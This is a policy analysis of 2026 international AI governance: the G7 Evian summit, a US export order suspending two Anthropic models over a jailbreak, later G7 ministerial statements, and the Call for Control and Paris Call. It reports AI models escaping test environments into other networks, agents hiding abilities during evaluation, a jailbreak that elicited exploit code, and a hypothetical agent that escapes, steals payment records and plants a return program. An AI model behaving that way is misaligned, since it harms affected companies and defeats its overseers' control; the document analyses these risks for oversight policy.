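OpenAI could meet all 72 provisions of the ETSI standard without making GPT-6.2 Astra any worse at breaking into AISI's test network, because Britain decided at the start to cover only attacks on AI systems. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set that limit and left out both safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI", which other parts of government were handling.

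The agencies had good reason for that limit. Hardly anyone objects to protecting a hospital's chatbot from poisoned data. If the agencies had also tried to decide which abilities are too dangerous to release, they would have faced all the disputes that have stalled the G7 and the summits. They would probably have published much later, and perhaps without the United States.

But the separation has been harder to maintain since models broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. ETSI does require developers to keep their development environments separate, with technical controls and minimal permissions, but its stated aim is to keep non-public training data from leaking. Controls designed for that purpose might not stop a capable model that is looking for a way past them.

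The Five Eyes guidance on agents comes closer to addressing the problem. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation and may hide what they can do. They recommend testing agents in isolated environments and deliberately looking for unexpected abilities. ETSI could add similar requirements to the next version of its standard without deciding how capable a model is allowed to be. A developer would have to show that an outside team had tried and failed to get a model out of the test environment.

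## The Evian summit of June 2026

Two days after the G7's cyber agencies issued their declaration on advanced AI, the digital ministers met in the same city to agree a broader one. Their text of 29 May was supposed to prepare for the leaders' summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Between the two meetings, the US government barred foreigners from using two American frontier models. At the summit, the leaders discussed AI over lunch with the heads of AI companies but did not issue a declaration on it.

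### The ministers' limited deal

The ministers' declaration covers secure AI, the use of AI by small firms, the energy and resources computing consumes, and the protection of children online. Energy was the hardest subject to agree on. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* describes it as a key sticking point with the United States, and Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributes the weak language on data centres to American reservations. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise commitments from Washington, but she considered it progress that the Americans had agreed the subject needed discussing.

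The published text has two stray closing square brackets in its passage on energy, one of them after "affordable". Drafters put square brackets around words that some government has yet to accept, so the leftover brackets suggest that the wording was still open late in the negotiations, though they don't show who objected to what.

The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers agreed more easily on the security of AI. They recognised that criminals and hostile states might misuse AI for hacking or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to such risks. They also promised to start discussions with members of the Network and the OECD on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. This could help governments tell whether a "High" rating from OpenAI means the same thing as the rating another developer gives a similar model on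 its own scale.

That promise was useful but small. The ministers committed to starting a conversation but set no date for a result, and the word "frontier" does not appear in their declaration.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of approved partners, for defending computer systems.

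At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

The government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company shut both models down for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept working.

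In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) also gives the reason as fear that safeguards could be bypassed.

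Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it repeated the test, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check, unlike the government's letter.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

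A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to notify a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a specific frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

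Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the department cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department applied its order to foreigners of every nationality. The ban applied equally to Russian spies and to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

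The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that releases controlled technology to a French engineer living in San Francisco on a work visa has exported it to France, even if nothing leaves California. Giving the engineer a copy of the model's weights would probably qualify, but an engineer who uses the model only types a question and reads the answer. The bureau that administers the rules explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

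The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from the original. If enough answers amount to a rough copy, access starts to look like release. The Harvard essay counters that giving a foreigner the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

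Before the letter became public, Lawfare, a legal website, found the framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written once the text was available, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

### How access came back

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", at first a set of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, by Axios' count (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

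In the meantime, the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. Lutnick said publicly that officials had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but he didn't say what would have counted as misaligned.

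Anthropic has pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. The company has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

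On this scale, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the third, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the two scores, and the companies' draft does not specify whether a given score should lead to a patch or a worldwide shutdown. A shared threshold would have given officials in Washington a standard to cite, and governments in London, Paris and Tokyo a way to judge whether the order was reasonable.

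### The lunch on 17 June

Both models were still offline when the leaders met 11 technology executives for a lunch of more than two hours on the last day of the summit. Trump brought Lutnick, whose department had issued the order five days earlier, and the secretaries of state and the treasury. When POLITICO asked Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, whether the group had discussed the suspension, he said, "No, it wasn't addressed head-on" (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). They had talked about the interdependence of supply chains instead.

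Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition, led by the United States, to shape international rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, traces this to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously, so the details are less certain than the speeches that others gave on the record. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* lists three parts of Amodei's proposal:

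- structured access to frontier models;
- a trade framework for chips and critical components that excludes China;
- coordinated responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Only the last of these closely resembles the safety cooperation that governments discussed at Bletchley. The first would have helped Anthropic with its immediate problem, since it had just lost all its foreign customers for Fable 5 because of an order that made no exception for allies.

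In a speech to the leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give countries a place to cooperate (Newsday, 2026). He also told them not to leave the job to companies like his own. His proposal sounds more international than the Amodei plan, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead the process. Lehane also said that standards could be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026).

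On that reading, foreign governments would sign up to a standard partly to avoid being cut off. Under the Hiroshima code, by contrast, companies made promises so that governments and customers would trust them. Tying access to a standard would make it much easier to get countries to join, but much harder for them to criticise it.

Mensch saw the danger, and told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is how a company becomes "unassailable" in other countries. He was not neutral, since Mistral competes with the American laboratories and would lose from rules written around their products, but neither was anyone else from the industry at the table. Victor Riparbelli, of the British company Synthesia, thought standards were the most realistic thing for the group to agree on.

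### What the other leaders wanted

Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, Reuters, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He expected wider access within weeks, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries or companies. Macron called it "a good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models but "a bad thing" that its reaction was "strictly nationalist" (Arab News, 2026, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*). He also said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

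Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best ones. "We test planes before flying them," she said at the lunch, according to Reuters, and she thought Europe and America could lead in AI as they had in aviation safety. The comparison is good but demanding, because American and European aviation authorities accept many of each other's safety findings under a formal agreement, and each has the power to ground a plane.

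On his way to Evian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the Anthropic affair showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. But at the lunch, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead the proposed coalition. These positions are compatible if he wanted American models now and a fallback later, which was roughly Macron's approach too.

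The seven governments disagree about regulating AI, but they could readily agree that China shouldn't get the best models. One participant's notes, which POLITICO saw, record several mentions of China. Macron presented better regulation as a way to keep the best models from authoritarian regimes. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful with it".

### Was there a joint statement on AI?

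The news agencies seemed to disagree about whether the leaders had issued a joint statement. Stargardter wrote that the leaders had said "in a joint statement" that they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. An earlier version of that report, carried by iTnews, opens with the leaders pledging closer coordination on AI, so readers could easily assume that the statement was about AI. But DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that the leaders "did not agree on a joint declaration".

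Both agencies were describing real events. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, named the nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. Their subjects were geopolitical crises, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None was about frontier AI. The pledge that Reuters reported is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which is mostly about trade imbalances and energy. Its last sentence moves on to quantum technology. The rest contains three requests:

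| Whom the leaders address | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors | To "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in finance, together with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies, while considering productivity and labour markets |
| The G7 Cyber Expert Group | To share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", in light of recent developments in frontier models |
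| Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions" | To have further dialogue within existing G7 groups |

The leaders' request was weaker than the Reuters summary suggests. They asked finance officials to discuss AI but required no written assessment and set no deadline, and they did not ask the cyber experts about labour markets. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) understandably puts the word "discuss" in quotation marks.

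The Cyber Expert Group belongs to the financial authorities, so it is a sensible body to ask whether Mythos 5 could help someone break into a payment system. But it has no particular expertise in how a laboratory should test a model before release, or in who should be allowed to use one. The national cyber agencies, which had written the G7's most technical texts on AI, were only encouraged to keep talking.

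A bank supervisor in Frankfurt could therefore cite the paragraph to get a meeting with American colleagues about frontier models, but it sets out nothing for developers to do.

### The line about common standards

A month after the summit, Bitter (2026), a member of the G7 Research Group, described a much more substantial agreement. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter writes that every leader at Evian backed data sharing, impartial testing of AI models and "common standards" for assessing them. This is only part of Bitter's sentence. On its own, it would mean that the leaders committed to common testing and that DPA missed the main news of the day.

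The line comes from the G7 leaders' call on a safe digital space for minors. The full sentence is about evaluating the effects of AI models and algorithms on minors' safety, but Bitter's quotation stops just before those words. The verb is also weaker, since the leaders only observed that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from common standards and did not agree there to set any. They promised to support research and evaluation in this area and asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year.

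A common test of whether a chatbot harms teenagers would be worth having, but it would face the same problems of translation, grading and settings that the AI institutes met in their joint exercises. Governments also couldn't use it to judge whether Fable 5 was safe to export.

### Macron's platform

At his closing press conference, Macron announced the "platform for cooperation" that made headlines. It does not appear in any of the nine texts. He said France and its partners would build it over the coming months so that "a number of democracies" could establish common standards and share what they learned about how frontier models affect cybersecurity and security more broadly. Ministers would meet in September to finalise the work, and several leaders would also meet.

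"This is exactly what we have agreed upon," Macron said. Others at the lunch gave similar accounts. Lehane spoke of a "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told reporters that "the consensus was we need something". Given these remarks, the leaders probably did broadly support the idea. But no other government had approved Macron's wording, and a host's remarks to journalists carry even less weight than a chair's statement.

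Macron left most of the practical questions open. He didn't say whether South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya, which had sent leaders to Evian, would be members of the platform. He also didn't say who would lead it, which was more awkward because Lehane expected the United States to lead and Macron had spent the day criticising Washington's unilateral actions. Without the United States, the platform would set standards for models that its members might not be allowed to use, let alone test.

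The standards were vague as well. Macron wanted to prevent frontier models from "falling into the hands" of authoritarian regimes and people who could threaten security, which could happen in at least three ways. Spies could steal the weights, which calls for rules on locks, logs and staff. A company could sell access to the wrong customer, which calls for checks on customers. An ordinary user could jailbreak a public version, which calls for an agreed way to test safeguards. Each of these measures needs different experts, and only an agreed way to test safeguards would have helped with the dispute over Fable 5.

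Macron told reporters that the relevant agencies should cooperate first, so that governments had a smooth relationship on security and cybersecurity. He described the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier French and Canadian initiative hosted by the OECD, as a start that the G7 now had to go beyond. In his prepared remarks, he did not mention the comparison of risk frameworks that his digital minister had negotiated less than three weeks before, although it was the closest thing the G7 had to a work plan.

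### Why there was no declaration

DPA, Reuters and POLITICO do not report that any government rejected a draft on frontier AI, and quite possibly nobody wrote one. DPA's phrase "did not agree" does suggest, however, that the leaders tried and failed. Some explanations for the lack of an agreement have much more evidence than others.

The American position is the best-supported explanation for what the agenda left out. According to Chatham House, France built the agenda to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept, including broad governance of digital technology. This is an expert's judgement, published without a supporting document or named official, but it fits the public record. The head of the US delegation had "totally" rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, Canada had left awkward subjects off the agenda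 a year earlier, and in May the French minister had needed months of talks to get a few sentences on energy.

American officials had, however, accepted some texts on AI: the ministers' declaration, the cyber agencies' declaration and the paragraph in the growth statement. At the lunch they also discussed standards that the United States would lead. They might have agreed to a short text on testing, but probably not to one on regulation, the word Macron kept using.

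The dispute over Anthropic's models explains the lack of a declaration less well than its news coverage suggests. The order came three days before the summit, after the sherpas had been at work for months, so it can't explain why no declaration was in preparation. It might explain why nobody added one at the last minute. The leaders were able to respond quickly to other events, and unanimously welcomed an American deal with Iran that the two sides had yet to sign. But any honest text on frontier models would have had to address access, while Anthropic and the Commerce Department were still negotiating. That is a plausible reason for the leaders' silence, though no participant has given it. POLITICO's sources thought the dispute had, if anything, revived the idea of cooperating.

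There is no evidence that European ambitions for technological sovereignty hindered a declaration. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, did say that week that the country could not rely on "the goodwill of certain partners", according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. But Macron, von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, all asked for more cooperation with Washington, and a government can fund its own models while signing a text about how to test everyone's. Sovereignty is more likely to cause disagreement later, when the members of a platform have to decide whose tests to use.

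Shortage of time also explains little, because officials draft summit texts in advance and had found time for one on cancer. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, spoke of a "packed agenda" of economic imbalances, wars and Ebola, and Ukraine and Iran took up most of the leaders' meetings. That would account only for a short discussion of AI on the final day.

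Chatham House points out that France could have published a further declaration with the other willing members and the guest countries, without asking the United States to sign. France chose instead to avoid any risk of alienating Trump, who in return stayed to the end.

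## After Evian: the October 2026 ministers' meeting

Macron had said at Evian that ministers would meet in September to finalise the platform for cooperation among democracies. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. France published a chair's statement on AI security and proposed an "international platform" for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. Talks on launching that platform are due to follow. It is the only new platform in 春夏冬's detailed account, which is based on the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation of the statement.

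The session was officially a follow-up to the May ministerial meeting and the Evian summit, so France had not dropped the subject of frontier AI. The ministers established no common standards, though Macron had spoken of doing so.

### Why October, and why a chair's statement?

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about AI safety, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It isn't clear whether all seven governments took part, or whether this was the meeting Macron had in mind. If it was, the October meeting was a second round; if not, the ministers met about three weeks late, and 春夏冬 gives no reason for the delay. The break-ins OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer may have given officials more to negotiate, but that is only a guess.

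The form of the October text is also unexplained. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records that the same group of ministers adopted a joint declaration on 29 May, so they were able to agree on one. France may have wanted to publish something quickly after a short online meeting, or it may have found that at least one government would not sign.

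The statement's wording slightly supports the second explanation. "The French G7 presidency" recognises the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global", while other passages describe what the ministers discussed. France may have put only its own name to the sentence because someone else would not endorse it. Three weeks later, almost the same sentence appeared in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a separate text published by the Dutch foreign ministry, so at least one government outside the G7 was comfortable with it.

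This is weak evidence, especially as it depends on a provisional translation. The United States attended the October meeting, and its record makes it the country most likely to have objected, but 春夏冬 reports no objection from it or anyone else.

France also limited the discussion of AI security to the G7 members, the EU and the OECD. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers only for the session on minors. The chair's statement recommends using the work of the network of AI testing institutes, but Kenya and South Korea, which belong to the network, were absent when the G7 discussed how to do so.

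### What the ministers discussed, item by item

The statement opens with the "transformative opportunities" of AI in productivity, public services, science and medicine. France then divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. One covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, meaning that the developer can't stop that behaviour. The other covers misuse by people who want to hack computers or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

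The G7 ministers' May declaration already included the misuse risks. Governments at Bletchley had also distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, but loss of control was much less hypothetical after the summer's break-ins.

The ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of a model's life, explicitly including before release. That matters because the break-ins happened during testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But 春夏冬's account includes no list of measures, no minimum that every developer should meet and no one to check that they do. The ministers also did not take up a halt to development, which Japan's Communist Party had urged its government to seek from other countries.

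In the firmest passage, France concludes that G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. To put this into practice, governments would have to decide what counts as an incident, who reports it and how soon. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 currently differ on all three.

France did not propose a new institution to do this work. It considered it useful to draw on bodies that already exist, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts:

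- the international network of AI testing institutes;
- the standards bodies ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

春夏冬 sees an advantage for Japan in this approach. Governments would compete over the design and leadership of a new organisation, whereas Japan can bring the Hiroshima framework into the existing bodies' discussions unchanged. Other governments might find the approach attractive for the same reason, since most already have people in these bodies. But the G7 also inherits the bodies' weaknesses. For example, the testing institutes had yet to publish full guidance on testing agents, and the OECD doesn't check whether the reports it receives are true.

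The last item is a "dedicated high-level group" to help the parts of the G7 that deal with frontier models coordinate, including when a serious development moves quickly and affects several of them at once. The ministers "were able to consider" this among several ways to build on the existing channels, but they did not agree to set it up.

| Item | What the ministers or the chair did | Status |
|---|---|---|
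| Risks, including loss of control | France listed them | Described, with no agreed response |
| Measures before and after release | Ministers discussed what developers could do | Only discussed |
| Sharing information on risks and incidents | France stated the need for a coordinated and converging approach | Recommended |
| Use of existing bodies | France called it useful | Recommended |
| Dedicated high-level group | Ministers considered it as one option | Only discussed |

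None of the items has been decided, and even the two recommendations come only from the chair. In May the ministers made a narrower promise, to start discussions on making risk assessment frameworks comparable, but every member agreed to it.

Japan offered some practical help. Its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, promised to work with G7 countries and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information, and said the Hiroshima process had to respond quickly to new risks. His other two contributions were about spreading the G7's approach to more countries, which would do little to help the seven governments decide what to do about an escaped model.

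### Canada's technology stability board

Solomon had described a more ambitious plan four weeks earlier. He told reporters that he and his G7 counterparts had discussed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the previous week that a global body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

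CP24's headline says Solomon is "working with G7" to set up the organisation, but he said only that he had talked to other ministers about it. The article quotes none of those ministers. It also gives no budget, location or list of members, and doesn't explain what would happen if a model failed its evaluation.

Carney's comparison is informative because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. G20 leaders created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but members review one another's progress in carrying them out. It also publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, and national regulators hold those banks to stricter rules.

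An AI body modelled closely on the Financial Stability Board might list the developers whose models could do the most harm, recommend how governments should supervise them, and check whether the governments had done so. The Board doesn't inspect banks' books itself, and the AI body would likewise not need a laboratory or access to unreleased models.

If Solomon's board ran its own evaluations, it would have to compete with the existing institutes for a small pool of experts and persuade mostly American companies to give it access. It could avoid some of this by commissioning tests from those institutes, but then it would be much like the network that Canada already belongs to.

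The October text keeps Solomon's focus on the period before release but assigns the work to different people. Developers would take the measures, and existing bodies would help voluntarily. The high-level group would coordinate governments and, as far as 春夏冬's account shows, would not evaluate models.

The group might grow into something like Solomon's board, as the G7's financial forum grew into today's financial board. But 春夏冬 doesn't mention the Canadian proposal, so there is no sign that the other ministers saw the group as a first step. Canada had more success with a smaller arrangement, the AI security partnership it renewed with Britain a week before the October meeting.

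### If an agent broke into a company in Osaka

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday in Japan. The agent escapes its test environment, finds a reused password and enters the network of a payments company in Osaka. It copies customer records and installs a program that would let it return. Six hours later the developer notices and shuts the agent down, but doesn't know whether the program in Osaka is still running.

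Japan belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the EU, so it can't count on the alliance's intelligence channels or on a report to the EU's AI Office. The G7 channels are therefore more useful to Japan than to Canada or Germany.

The chair's statement does not oblige the developer to tell anyone. Suppose it calls the US cyber agency, CISA, anyway, and CISA alerts the rest of the government. 春夏冬's account of the four existing channels doesn't cover how they would handle an incident, but judging by their membership, the calls might go like this:

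| Channel | Who might call whom | What Tokyo needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Working Group | CISA calls Japan's national cyber office | How the agent got in, and how to find and remove its program |
| Cyber Expert Group | The US Treasury calls Japan's financial regulator and central bank | Whether payments are at risk, and whether banks should disconnect |
| Digital and Technology Working Group | US digital officials call the communications ministry | Which model it was, which controls failed, and whether other copies are running |
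| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The State Department calls the foreign ministry | That the break-in was an accident and not American spying |

The cyber agencies would probably do their part well, since they routinely trace intruders. The diplomats' call could be more urgent than it looks, because until it comes, the company in Osaka can see only that somebody using American servers has stolen its customers' records. Officials in Tokyo, meanwhile, have to consider whether a criminal or a foreign government was responsible.

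By Saturday night, four sets of Japanese officials might each have a partial account. The bank supervisors might know that records were missing but not that the agent could return. The communications ministry might know which model was involved but not that a bank was considering disconnecting. No one would be specifically responsible for asking whether the same agent had entered a company in Toronto or Munich.

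A high-level group could help with this if each government appointed one senior official whom the others could reach on weekends. The American member could give all the governments the same account at once. Canada and Germany could then search for the program before they knew of any break-in at home. The members could also agree which channel would deal with the banks and what to tell the public.

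春夏冬 points out that the four channels involve different ministries, so Japan would need an arrangement among them before it could take a useful part in such a group. Otherwise, its official would need permission from four ministries to speak, and would just be adding a fifth conversation to the four already under way.

The group could also slow the response. If CISA had to wait for senior officials to meet before sending technical details to Tokyo, the program in Osaka would have more time to do damage. The cyber agencies should be free to share those details immediately and tell the group afterwards.

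Even a well-run group could not make the developer share information, or make the United States pass on what the developer told it. That information might embarrass an American company or reveal a flaw that American agencies would rather keep secret. Governments could get some of the same benefits from an agreed reporting form and a contact list, without creating a new group.

### The foreign ministers' declaration in November

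Some of the discussion continued bilaterally. French and Japanese officials met in Tokyo on 5 November for their first talks on information technology policy in almost two years. The agenda included AI security, mobile networks, quantum technology and the protection of minors (日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026)).

The G7 foreign ministers, whose officials run the Ise-Shima group, met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Unlike the October meeting on AI security, this one produced a joint text, which opens with long passages on Ukraine and the Middle East (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026)).

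According to *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, the ministers noted that AI carries risks and that malicious actors could use it for cyberattacks and crime. They also stressed the need to strengthen security in AI governance. Haberler's summary refers to AI technologies in general, not frontier models specifically.

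Because the declaration was joint, Washington accepted its sentence linking AI governance with security just nine months after the US delegation had rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because each government can strengthen security through its own laws, and the G7 had already recognised in May that hacking by hostile actors was a risk.

### Who holds the chair in 2027

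The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will decide whether the high-level group goes any further. The October statement doesn't bind the next chair, which can call a meeting to set up the group or leave it off the agenda.

American leadership might make such a group more useful. Most of the leading developers are American, and officials in Washington can get answers from them outside working hours more easily than officials in Paris can. The US government might also be more willing to share information in a group it had designed. But it would then be chairing the group while having the most to explain whenever an American model escaped, and the other members would have little way to find out what it had left out of its account.

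Britain takes the G20 presidency in the same year, and Chatham House argued in December 2026 for using that forum. The G20 includes India, Brazil and South Korea, which the G7 left out of its October discussion of AI security. It also includes China, whose developers make many of the most capable open models and would fall outside a G7 agreement on incidents. The G20 has already turned a small G7 financial forum into a global one.

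The G20 would be a poor place to exchange details in the Osaka case. Few governments would describe an unpatched flaw in a payment system to a group that includes Russia and China, and the United States would have to agree to any consensus text there too. The New Delhi declaration, which nearly all G20 countries signed, also shows how little such a broad group may be willing to say about risk. Britain could more realistically aim for a common definition of an AI incident, which countries could agree on without revealing anything about their own networks.

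## Declarations without Washington: the Call for Control and the Paris Call

A government can draft an international text on frontier AI with a few partners and invite others to sign, without waiting for consensus in the G7 or the G20. Finland and Norway did this with the Call for Control in September 2026. France followed with the Paris Call on 9 November, while the G7 foreign ministers were meeting in the same city. The United States signed neither text, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call.

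### Finland and Norway's three demands

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their Call for Control at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met to discuss AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

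The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. The leaders start from the summer's break-ins, when AI systems got around test safeguards and into other people's computers. They then make three demands, each of a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
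2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

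*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders called for mandatory testing. They addressed that demand to companies, which can make a test compulsory for their own staff but can also drop it when a launch date gets close. Only a government can make testing compulsory for a company, and the leaders did not propose a law. The eight EU countries that signed at the launch already have one, since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

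The third demand is the boldest and the most heavily qualified. The institution can't convene states at a threshold until somebody sets one. Ministers promised at Seoul in 2024 to work on thresholds and apparently never finished. If the threshold were breaking into a network like AISI's Zero Energy without help, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it in all 12 runs. The institution would then have had to call a meeting about an American model based on British test results. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was among the Call's first signatories.

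Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They represented 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission.

The countries that signed at launch are an unusually mixed group, including Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, and South Africa and Türkiye, which had stayed out of the New Delhi declaration. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign, though the European Commission did too. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

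Canada's signature fits what its government was already doing. Evan Solomon described his "technology stability board" to reporters the day after Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the declaration. The board and the declaration both involve an international body with a role in checking models, but nobody has said publicly whether the two bodies are meant to be the same.

### From Macron's platform to the Paris Call

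Emmanuel Macron held a video working session on AI security with about fifty participants on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) gives the number of participants but not their names. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

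France published the result that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry called the same text the "Paris Declaration". In it, the signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and the Call for Control, which France had not signed at its launch.

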